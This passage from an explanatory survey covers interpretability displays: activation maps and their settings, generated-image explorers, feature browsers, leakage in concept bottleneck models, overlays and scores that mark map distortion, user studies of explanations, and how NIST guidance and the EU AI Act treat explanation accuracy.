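Van der Hoorn and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies house-number digits in street photographs with 93% accuracy. They mapped its activations for 5,000 images, using 512 numbers per image. One image showed a 1 that the network had misclassified as a 7. The ordinary UMAP map placed it only among the 7s, so an analyst might have concluded that its activations had nothing in common with those of the 1s. The new map also placed a copy among the 1s.

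In a map of handwritten digits, the method split an 8 between a group of 8s and three 1s, which looks wrong to a person. The distances came from compressed pixel values, and by that measure the 8 was close to both groups. A split therefore shows that a point is ambiguous under the chosen distance measure, which may not match human judgement or the way a model uses the activation.

Thinning the network could damage the map, so the researchers compared maps of the thinned and full networks, allowing for the usual variation between UMAP runs. For two sets of digit images and a set of 675 research papers, thinning made little difference to which neighbours the maps preserved. For 40,000 mouse cells, maps of the thinned network preserved the original neighbours about 85% as well as maps of the full network did.

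These tests cover the thinning but not the finished maps with copies, since the standard quality scores assume one position per point. Van der Hoorn and colleagues also didn't test whether people read the new maps more accurately. The number of crosses depends on the settings, and building the network with more neighbours mostly led to fewer splits. The method also misses groups of points that lie between clusters. If twenty points lie between two clusters, they form their own neighbourhood and none gets a copy.

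### A setting that changes the neighbours

When a cluster splits after someone changes a setting, the program may have arranged the same neighbours differently, or the setting may have changed which neighbours count. *LambdaLens* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines a setting of the second kind in SG-t-SNE-Π, a version of t-SNE that starts from a network in which the weights of each point's links add up to 1.

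The user chooses a number λ. For each point, the program finds the exponent γ for which

Σᵢ pᵢ^γ = λ

where pᵢ is the weight of the link to neighbour i. It then replaces each weight with pᵢ^γ / λ. The table shows what happens to a point with two neighbours, whose original weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

| λ | γ | Weight of the closer neighbour | Weight of the other neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
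| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6.25 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Once λ exceeds a point's number of neighbours, their order reverses and the program gives the highest priority to keeping the weakest link short. At λ = 6.25, a point with ten neighbours therefore still has them in the original order. If all of a point's links have the same weight, λ has no effect on them.

The LambdaLens procedure measures how much this matters for a given network. It draws maps with 16 values of λ from 0.1 to 150, keeping the data, starting positions and other settings the same. It then rotates or reflects the maps to match as closely as possible and measures how far the points moved, as a fraction of the map's typical radius. It also scores how well each map represents known classes. Fixing the starting positions is essential because random ones alone moved the points by roughly 17 to 27%.

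Wang and colleagues tested six networks. In Cora, which links 2,708 research papers by citation, points moved by an average of 85% between two settings, and the class score rose from 0.922 at λ = 1 to 0.966 at λ = 20. In a network of 70,000 handwritten digits, the average movement was under 10% and the score hardly changed. A reader would need to know λ to interpret the Cora map but could largely ignore it for the digits. Variation in the number of links per point didn't predict this difference, since that variation was largest in PubMed, another citation network, where points moved by only 19%.

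On the four networks with known classes, trying four values of λ gave between 98.48% and 100% of the best class score found with all 16. So the audit can take little computation, at least for choosing a setting. It can also show when switching methods would help more than tuning. On Citeseer, a third citation network, PHATE, a different mapping method, scored 0.855 on a related measure, compared with 0.754 for SG-t-SNE-Π.

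A map can have a high class score without preserving the original neighbours. On Cora, setting λ to 20 gives a high score but reverses the order of any unequal neighbour weights for every paper with fewer than 20 links. If an analyst picks the setting that best separates known classes, the separation on the map is no longer independent evidence that those classes exist in the data. Wang and colleagues didn't test model activations or human readers. The same design would work for perplexity in ordinary t-SNE, which also changes the neighbour weights before the layout begins.

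### From a dot back to an image

Readers can check some of what a map suggests if they can click on a dot to see the input behind it, but the empty space between dots has no inputs to show. LAPEX, a system that Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, fills that space with generated images.

It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses images into a small latent space and turns any point in that space back into an image. The researchers trained one on the same images as the classifier they wanted to study. A user can pick any location on the map and see the image it produces and how the classifier labels that image. They can also move a slider between two chosen locations and watch, for instance, a sandal turn into a boot until the classifier's label changes.

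The map shows the autoencoder's latent space, not the classifier's, and Vanbrabant and colleagues say it isn't a faithful picture of how the classifier divides up its inputs. Their interactive version shows the autoencoder's reconstruction of each dot's image, which the classifier may label differently from the original. Each dot can therefore have coloured slices showing the classifier's label for the original, its label for the reconstruction, and the correct label.

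More is lost when the latent space has more than two dimensions. The one for pictures of clothing had 16, and the map showed the top two principal components. The program colours the background by generating an image for each point on this plane and classifying it, but most of the dots lie off the plane. The colour under a dot can therefore be the classifier's label for a different image.

Sixteen researchers with a computing background used both LAPEX and a static t-SNE map of the classifier's outputs, one with handwritten digits and the other with clothing. When asked how to change an image from one class into another, they scored 90% with LAPEX and 63% with the static map. The difference was statistically significant, but its confidence interval ran from 4 to 52 percentage points. The interactive tools may not account for the whole difference, because the two displays also used different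 maps.

When participants had to find the boundary between two classes, scores didn't differ significantly between displays. But the eight people who used the static map second were more confident with it, apparently because t-SNE drew the clusters further apart. t-SNE exaggerates gaps, so that confidence may not have been justified.

The main danger of generated images is that they can lead people to trust a classifier in regions with no real data. In one task, participants ranked three regions of the map by how much they trusted the classifier there. One region contained a single class, one had overlapping classes and one had no real data. With LAPEX, nine of the 16 participants ranked the empty region above a region that they had trusted more on the static map. In the empty region, they had seen clear generated images with confident labels. The datasets also differed between the two rankings,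 which may explain some of the changes, but Vanbrabant and colleagues observed at least one participant change their ranking right after looking at the generated images.

Several participants wanted to compare just two classes, so the researchers added a view with axes chosen for that comparison. It varies each of the autoencoder's dimensions in turn for 32 sample images and picks the two that change the generated images most. These axes suit the user's question better than principal components do, but a large visible change may not affect the classifier's output. The researchers haven't tested this view with users.

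### Browsing 36,864 features

A reader can inspect the texts that activate a feature in a language model, though these models have no equivalent of an image to open. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents a browser for the 36,864 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on SmolLM2, a small open model. A language model labeled each feature from the 16 passages that activated it most. A second program turned the labels into vectors, and a hierarchical version of UMAP arranged these on maps with different levels of detail.

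The top map shows only representative features, which keeps it uncluttered. Selecting one opens a map of the features it stands for, and selecting a feature shows its label and passages. In the researchers' example, a representative for symbols and markers opened into 20 features, including separate groups for programming tokens, placeholders and list separators.

A feature's position on these maps depends on the wording of its label, not on its direction in the model's latent space. Two features can be close together because a language model described them in similar terms, and a mislabelled feature will be in the wrong place. The browser also treats features with few similar neighbours as candidates for rare concepts, but a feature could also have few neighbours because its label is unusual. Readers can catch some of these errors by looking at the passages, though top examples can mislead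 too, as BERT's neuron 221 showed. Marcílio-Jr and Eler report no user study, so it isn't known whether the browser helps people find features faster or understand them better.

### Making the answer pass through named concepts

All these methods work on a model that already exists. A *concept bottleneck model* instead builds readable numbers into the model itself. One part, g, turns an input x into scores for concepts that people have named, and a second part, f, uses only those scores to produce the answer:

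ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

For a photograph of a bird, the scores might stand for black wings or a medium-sized body, and the answer would be the species. A user who sees that the model has scored "black wings" wrongly can correct the score, and f then produces a new answer. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer.

However, a score can contain more than its name suggests. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its concepts include the tumour's grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. Suppose the model works like this:

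| Tumour grade | Has the cancer spread? | Score for "high grade" | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 0.9 | Whole body |
| High | No | 0.8 | Local |
| Low | Yes | 0.2 | Whole body |
| Low | No | 0.1 | Local |

When rounded to yes or no, the model's scores always give the right grade, but the treatment depends entirely on the small differences that rounding removes. These differences are an example of *leakage*, information in a concept score that doesn't belong to the concept. Leakage also makes corrections dangerous. If a doctor decides that the first patient's tumour is low grade and changes 0.9 to 0, the model may treat 0 like the nearby 0.1 and recommend local treatment, even though the cancer has spread.

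Training can encourage leakage. A common method trains both parts together to minimise

w × (error in the concepts) + (error in the answer)

When w is small, the model gains more from a better answer than it loses from a distorted concept. Parisini and colleagues showed this with an artificial task whose answer was yes if at least one of two concepts was present. When w was 0.01, the scores for the first concept followed the final answer more closely than they followed the concept itself.

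### Measuring a leak

Leakage doesn't lower a model's accuracy, so ordinary tests miss it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes taking the concepts least correlated with the answer and training two simple classifiers to predict the answer from them, one using the concepts' true values and the other using the model's scores. If the scores predict the answer much better, they contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

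Parisini and colleagues measure the same thing in bits. Their *concepts-task leakage* score, as set out in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where cᵢ is the true concept, ĉᵢ its score, y the correct answer and H(y) the answer's entropy. If the four cases in the table are equally common, the true grade reveals nothing about the treatment and the score reveals it completely. CTL is then (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. A companion score, *interconcept leakage* (ICL), measures whether two concept scores reveal more about each other than the true concepts do.

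CTL and ICL can both miss information that several concepts hold jointly. Suppose the last digits of two concept scores both look random but are equal exactly when the answer is yes. Neither score alone reveals the answer or anything about the other score, so CTL and ICL are zero, but the two scores together determine the answer. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) avoids this by considering all the concept scores together. It defines leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the information the scores add about the answer when the true concepts are already known. This quantity is harder to estimate than CTL or ICL.

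A low leakage score also doesn't guarantee a readable model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck had a leakage score (CTL) of 0.052, and a *concept embedding model*, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, had 0.098. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a design that predicts the answer directly from the image. Its concept scores contain almost no extra information because the answer doesn't depend on them.

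### What it costs to stop the leak

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 and train f on the true concepts, separately from g. Parisini and colleagues hold that such a *hard* bottleneck can't leak by definition. The mistakes g makes could still carry extra information, for example if it got the grade wrong more often when the cancer had spread, but f wasn't trained on those mistakes and so couldn't have learned to use them.

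How much rounding reduces accuracy depends on which concepts are missing. In the cancer example, it would reduce the model's accuracy from 100% to 50%, no better than guessing. If the concepts included the spread of the cancer, and g could detect it, rounding would not reduce accuracy at all. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that when concepts were removed from models that identify birds, the models that limit leakage lost more accuracy than the others. Adding the missing concepts would avoid the trade-off, but experts have to identify them and label them for every training example.

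Espinosa Zarlenga argues that complete sets of concepts are so rare that some leakage is necessary. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when a user corrects its concepts. He proposes training models to give the right answer when all the concepts have been corrected, which would address the doctor's problem in the example. He also led the development of concept embedding models, which Parisini and colleagues criticise for favouring accuracy over interpretability.

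He adds that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if concepts are missing, which seems too strong. With a hard bottleneck, the list of concepts is enough to work out what the model will answer, even when the answer is wrong. A leaky model can give different treatments to two patients with the same list. Neither model's list can explain why the correct treatments for those patients differ, but the leaky model's list also omits information the model used to reach its own answer. A user who mainly wants accurate answers that improve with correction may accept leakage, but someone auditing the model's decisions probably shouldn't.

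*Supervised disentanglement* applies the same idea to models that generate images. Labels remove the ambiguity that unsupervised methods can't resolve. A coordinate that mixes position and brightness equally can explain only half the variance in position, while one that encodes position alone can explain all of it, so training can assign one coordinate to each labelled factor. The coordinates for any unlabelled factors remain as arbitrary as before, and information about those factors can leak into the labelled coordinates.

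### Which method for which question?

An analyst can plot new activations along a probe's direction to find out whether a model distinguishes two kinds of input, such as harmful and harmless requests. They also need to intervene on the model to find out whether the distinction affects its answers. Someone exploring a layer without a particular question is better off with a neighbour map, redrawn with several settings to see which clusters persist. Splitting ambiguous points on a map can reveal a second group of neighbours for a misclassified input, but a list of the input's nearest neighbours in the latent space gives the same information without a map.

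Generated images are useful for exploring what would change a classifier's answer, as long as the user then tests the suggested change on real inputs. A feature browser helps users find candidates among thousands of features, but they must then use the passages and interventions to confirm what those features do. A concept bottleneck is worth the labelling work when people will have to check or correct individual decisions. If they also need to reconstruct each answer from the concepts, developers should use a hard bottleneck and measure the loss of accuracy before anyone relies on it.

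## How can an explanation show its reader what is missing?

Even a display that suits its reader's question leaves something out, and readers can allow for the gap only if they know about it. Attribution graphs use error nodes to mark what they can't explain, and Shapley residuals similarly show what importance scores leave out. Most maps, heatmaps and feature charts don't mark what they omit. Researchers have proposed several ways to add such marks, especially to maps, but have seldom tested whether readers use the marks.

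### What people do without a warning

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes how 11 data scientists at a large technology company used interpretability tools. Each received a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, along with charts of how the inputs affected its predictions. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate function of each input, so a chart can show each function exactly.

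The researchers had planted faults in the data. They replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The charts showed a spike in predicted income at 38, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One participant wasn't sure why the spike was there, but wrote that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were looking for, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

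The charts accurately showed that the model had learned to favour 38-year-olds, but not that someone had filled in the ages, much as the line chart of world energy use couldn't show the missing countries.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for use or how often they voiced suspicions. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready.

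Although everyone in the survey had access to a tutorial on the charts, at most 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis measured on any of the three chart types, and about half misunderstood it completely. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

The study used one small table of data, and the deployment decision was hypothetical. No group received a statement of what the charts left out, so the study can't show whether one would have helped. It does suggest that putting an explanation in the documentation is not enough.

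Recent studies are much smaller. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a display of the features behind a prediction and reports that all three test users thought it would help them avoid over-trusting a model. Only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction, and the other two were unsure. The study did not measure whether the users' trust was justified.

*InfoCIR* (Dravilas, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that searches for images using a picture and a written change, such as a photograph of a green apple and the words "a red apple". The tool offers a UMAP map, a heatmap, word-importance charts and suggestions for better wording. Three of eight master's students found their target image within five minutes using a plain version, and seven did so with the full tool. But all eight used the plain version first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Most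 found the wording suggestions the most useful feature. One said the heatmap took too much time, and another said the map explained the structure but wasn't quick to use. The tool seems to have helped people find images, but they could do that without reading the map or the heatmap correctly.

User studies of maps are rare, according to de Bodt and colleagues. One study they cite found that people tend to treat a mapping method as a black box and ignore what it is designed to preserve. Some people who analyse latent spaces for a living are more careful. In interviews for *Emblaze* (2022), a tool for comparing these spaces, they described the distances on maps as error-prone and checked them with their own code. A warning on the display would probably matter most to readers who wouldn't think to check the distances or wouldn't be able to.

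### One score for the whole map

The simplest way to disclose what a map has lost is to print a score under it, such as trustworthiness or continuity. The score takes little space and lets a reader compare two maps of the same data. But a map with a good score can still be badly misleading.

*Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (Ros, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026) compares two maps of 2,000 points scattered at random over a flat square in three-dimensional space. PCA reproduces the square perfectly. t-SNE, with a perplexity of 30, breaks it into clumps separated by gaps that don't exist in the data. A reader would see clusters only in the t-SNE map, but the two maps get nearly the same trustworthiness scores because most points keep their neighbours.

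Their alternative, the Gap Index, measures the empty space between dots. It joins the dots into triangles that cover the map without overlapping. Each triangle has a counterpart in the original space with the same three points as corners. Let a be the triangle's share of the total area on the map and b its counterpart's share of the total area in the original space. The triangle's deformation is

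D = (a − b) / max(a, b)

which is positive if the map has stretched the triangle and negative if the map has compressed it. The index averages the sizes of these deformations, giving each triangle the weight max(a, b). The weights cancel the denominators, which leaves

Gap Index = Σ|a − b| / Σ max(a, b)

Suppose a map has only two triangles, which take up 80% and 20% of its area but each make up 50% of the total area in the original space. Their deformations are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and −0.3/0.5 = −0.6, and the index is (0.3 + 0.3)/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.46. A perfect map scores 0.

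In another test, Ros and colleagues started from a map of 5,000 random points in 200 dimensions and gradually pulled the dots towards or away from 50 chosen ones, which opened visible gaps. The Gap Index rose from 0.444 to 0.745, while the other scores they tracked hardly changed.

The index misses some distortions too. Stretching the whole map evenly in one direction doesn't change it, because every triangle keeps the same share of the area. If the original distances are all similar, as they were for the Wikipedia paragraphs, the index may mostly reflect how tightly the dots are packed on the map. Because it is a single score, a reader can't use it to work out which gap to distrust. Ros and colleagues compared it with other scores but didn't test it on readers.

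### Colouring the map where it is wrong

A reader who wants to know whether a gap is real needs the errors marked on the map itself. CheckViz, which Sylvain Lespinats and Michaël Aupetit published in 2011, colours the area around each dot on a two-way scale that shows two kinds of distortion at once. According to Ros and colleagues, Lespinats and Aupetit acknowledged two problems. Isolated dots have large areas around them, so their errors dominate the picture. Readers may also think the colour of an empty area describes that area, when it describes only the nearest dot.

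Ros and colleagues avoid both problems by colouring the triangles. A triangle is red if the map has stretched it, blue if the map has compressed it, and yellow if its share of the area is right. They applied this to a t-SNE map of the last hidden layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The map shows ten compact clusters of similar density. The colours show that the activations for 1 are more tightly packed than they appear on the map, and those for 5 are more spread out. The gaps between 4 and 9 and between 5 and 8 are especially intense red, so these pairs are closer in the latent space than they look.

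But the colours can also be misread, because they are relative to the rest of the map. Ros and colleagues also drew a PCA map of points on five faces of a cube. Four faces collapse into lines at the edge, and the fifth fills the middle. PCA draws the fifth face exactly, yet the overlay colours it red because it takes up nearly the whole map but only a fifth of the original surface. A reader who took red to mean "wrong" would distrust the one accurate part of the picture. Comparing raw areas instead of shares of the total area fixes this example but makes the whole t-SNE map of the flat square look stretched.

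An explanation can also show quantities that the mapping program has already computed. *t-viSNE* (2020) lets the user colour or resize each dot by its density in the original data (1/σᵢ) or by its share of the remaining t-SNE error. In one example, t-SNE draws three clusters of very different density as if they were equally dense, and showing the original density makes the difference visible again.

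However, neither density nor remaining loss can distinguish the "impostor" data sets of Bergam and colleagues from the originals. t-SNE computes the same similarities and widths σᵢ for an impostor as for the original, so if it also draws the same map, both quantities are identical and an overlay of either would not reveal the difference.

### The overlay that someone tested

Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit (2017), in *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts*, tested an overlay that shows distances in the original space. As the user moves a pointer over the map, the program colours the background by each point's original distance from the point nearest the pointer. White means close, blue means further away and black means furthest. A white patch far from the pointer means the map has separated points that are close in the original space. With an impostor data set, nearly everything except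 the selected point would be black, because all the distances are almost the same.

The researchers recruited 24 data analysts and asked each 64 questions about maps of eight data sets, half with the overlay and half without. They chose some questions because the map was misleading. The analysts had to decide whether a point was an outlier, whether it had the wrong label, whether two groups of points belonged to the same cluster, and how many clusters there were.

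Analysts were about 16 percentage points more accurate with the overlay on the two kinds of outlier question. They were 35 points more accurate overall at judging whether two groups belonged together, and 74 points more accurate on the difficult questions of this kind, which they nearly always got wrong with the bare map. The overlay didn't significantly improve their cluster counts. The counts were slightly worse when the clusters were well separated, perhaps because the colours show distances from only one point at a time and the analyst has to remember the rest.

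Answers also took about twice as long with the overlay, or three times as long for counting. The analysts always used the bare map first, so practice may have contributed to the gains, though it should then have improved their counting too. Their confidence in each answer was about the same with and without the overlay and had little to do with whether the answer was right. The overlay helped them answer specific questions about individual points, but not judge when they were wrong.

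This is good evidence for that overlay, but it doesn't directly apply to CheckViz or the Gap Index. Those show how much distortion there is, and the reader must work out what the map should have looked like. A pilot study for the experiment found that people counted clusters more accurately with smoothly blended colours than with a separate coloured area around each dot.

### Flagging doubtful points

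With a colour scale, readers must decide for themselves how much distortion is too much. A statistical test can set that threshold for them. Xia, Lee and Li (2024) developed one called scDEED for maps of single-cell data. It scores each cell by how well its neighbours on the map agree with its neighbours in the original data. By default, a cell's neighbours are the nearest half of all the cells, so the score reflects its general placement more than its closest neighbours.

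To decide which scores are bad, scDEED also maps a shuffled copy of the data, in which any agreement is due to chance. It labels a cell's placement *dubious* if the score is below the 5th percentile of the scores from the shuffled copy, and *trustworthy* if it is above the 95th. Placements in between get neither label.

A flag is easy to understand, but it doesn't show where the cell should have been. The absence of a flag also means little by itself, since a cell can go unflagged with a score no better than chance. Xia and colleagues suggest choosing the t-SNE or UMAP settings that minimise the number of dubious cells. This is sensible, but a low count is then partly a result of the selection. They evaluated the flags on data sets, which doesn't show whether seeing the flags helps biologists draw better conclusions.

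Other scores flag points that move when the data changes slightly. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) mention one such method for UMAP and another that gives each point separate scores for local and global distortion. They object that these scores show where a map is unstable but not what the alternative maps look like.

### Showing how the map changes

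Nylund and colleagues show the alternatives to a single map by drawing many maps of the same data. They ran UMAP on 31 data sets, up to 1,000 times each, with its default settings but different random numbers. They then aligned the maps and measured how much they differed. Some data sets gave almost the same map every time, while others varied a great deal. For an artificial set of circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible clusters changed between runs, so two analysts with the same data and settings could report different numbers of clusters.

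They tried five ways of showing this variation, which lose different things:

| Display | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Each point's median position, coloured by how much it moves | Which points are unstable | Where they move and how the clusters change |
| Several runs side by side | Changes in clusters and overall shape | The movement of single points |
| An ellipse around each point | How widely points and clusters spread | Whether a point drifts or jumps between two places |
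| Lines that follow each point from run to run | How the unstable points move | Typical positions and most single points |
| The density of dots over all runs, with contours | Clusters that persist | Single points |

The ellipses can suggest positions that never occur. If a point lands at −1 in half the runs and at 1 in the other half, its ellipse is centred on 0, where it never lands. Nylund and colleagues prefer medians to averages because, they say, a median position always appears in at least one run. That is true for each coordinate separately but not for the two together. If a point lands at (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1) in three runs, the medians of its coordinates give (1, 1), a position that doesn't appear in any of them.

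They also warn that a stable map can still show noise. When they drew points at random from a single round cloud in three dimensions, which has no clusters, 1,000 runs of UMAP gave nearly the same map. Its dense and empty patches came from chance variation in the sample. An analyst who repeated the run because UMAP's output varies could have concluded that the patches were real.

They address this by disturbing the data before each run, adding noise or leaving out some points. Patches that depend on chance features of the sample then tend to fade. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the problem without much effect on the usual quality scores. Larger disturbances made the combined maps worse at preserving close neighbours but generally better at showing large-scale structure.

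Comparing runs can't expose an error that every run makes. For example, a flat map can't keep four points equidistant, so every run will misplace them. Nylund and colleagues present their displays as exploratory and leave testing which ones help readers to future work.

### Warning the reader in words

Dravilas and colleagues warn in their paper that distances and directions on their map of images shouldn't be taken as faithful measures of meaning. Their description of the tool doesn't mention showing this warning on the screen, and their study didn't test whether the students knew about it. They also describe users comparing how images move on the map when the wording changes, which can easily lead to the error they warn about.

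The paper also describes how the program filters the activations before drawing the map, to reduce differences in artistic style and bring images of the same class closer together. This makes the clusters easier to recognise, but a clean separation on the map is then partly due to the filter and is weaker evidence of how the search model itself arranges the images.

*Ptolemy* (2026), which draws a UMAP map of data analyses, ranks four ways of reading the map from most to least trustworthy. It treats closeness and cluster membership as reliable. Under its ranking, two distant points are unrelated, but twice the distance doesn't mean twice as unrelated, and a point's absolute position has no meaning. This ranking is more useful than a general warning because it includes what readers may conclude. However, it overrates the first two readings, because maps often show false neighbours and exaggerated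 clusters.

Some evidence suggests that general warnings don't protect readers. Heulot and colleagues told analysts beforehand that maps contain false neighbours and torn clusters, and checked that they understood. With the bare map, the analysts still got nearly all the difficult questions about clusters wrong. They knew that some clusters might be torn, but not which ones. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, most people also couldn't explain the charts after the tutorials. Neither experiment compared people who had been warned with people who hadn't, so warnings may still have a smaller effect.

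### A disclosure for one plot

A short statement accompanying a plot can combine these methods. The example below, for the digit map by Ros and colleagues, uses the results in their article and marks the measurements an analyst would still have to make.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Layer | Last hidden layer of a small convolutional network with 99% accuracy; 64 numbers per image |
| Sample | 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, 1,000 of each digit |
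| Method and settings | t-SNE, perplexity 100; one run shown; *random seed to be added* |
| Variance kept | Not defined for t-SNE; *share kept by the first two principal components to be measured* |
| Neighbour errors | *Share of false neighbours among each point's ten nearest to be measured, for each digit* |
| Gaps | Gap Index 0.81, compared with 0.63 for multidimensional scaling; most gaps between clusters are heavily stretched |
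| Simplified proxy on new inputs | *Agreement with the network to be measured* |
| Readings to avoid | Equal density (1 is tighter than shown, 5 is looser); distance between clusters (4 and 9 are closer than shown); any conclusion about how the network recognises a digit |

The variance entry can't give a fraction of variance explained for the t-SNE map, because t-SNE provides no rule for turning a dot back into 64 numbers. It can give the fraction for principal components, which describes a different map but gives the reader some idea of how hard the layer is to flatten.

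The neighbour entry is a simple count. With 10,000 images and ten neighbours each, there are 100,000 pairs to check. If 60,000 of the pairs on the map were also neighbours in the latent space, the entry would read "40% of nearest neighbours are false". Separate figures for each digit would show whether one cluster was much less accurate than the average.

The test with a simplified proxy is also harder without a reconstruction. The picture seems to show that the network sorts images into ten groups. The analyst could test this by replacing each activation with the average of its cluster, running the network's final step and comparing the answers with the original ones. On ordinary test images, they would probably agree almost always, since the clusters nearly match the digits and the network is 99% accurate. Agreement on unfamiliar inputs, such as tilted digits or a different style of handwriting,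 would be more informative. In Friedman and colleagues' bracket experiment, an accurate entry would have been "nearly 100% on familiar patterns, considerably less on new ones".

An entry marked "to be measured" is useful too, because it keeps readers from assuming that someone has checked. Nobody has tested this format on readers, but experience with tutorials suggests that many would skip a table. Warnings about misreadings should therefore appear next to the picture, with the stretched gaps coloured on the map itself. The remaining entries should be available to anyone who wants to check them.

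### Do any rules require this?

Neither the main US guidance on explainable AI nor the two most relevant articles of the EU's AI Act explicitly requires anyone to state what an explanation leaves out.

In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary guidance, NIST IR 8312, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Under its principle of *explanation accuracy*, an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's process. The report allows a simple explanation to omit details that its audience doesn't need, but it doesn't recommend that developers tell that audience what they omitted or how accurate the explanation is.

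The principle of *knowledge limits* holds that a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. A bird classifier given a picture of an apple, for example, should report that it found no bird. The principle applies only to the system's answers, so a system could follow it perfectly and still show a misleading heatmap with each answer. Applied to explanations, the same idea would mean leaving blank any part of a map where the errors are too large.

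Article 13 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A regulator could argue that a known flaw in a built-in explanation is one of these limitations, but this isn't stated in the article. The accuracy requirement applies to the system, so a provider could report that a model is 95% accurate and give no figure for how accurate its explanations are.

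Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, if an organisation based the decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. The organisation must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This standard is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausible, meaning convincing to people. The article includes no test of whether the explanation matches what the model computed, and a rejected loan applicant has no explicit right to learn how the bank checked the explanation.

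The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in its Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.
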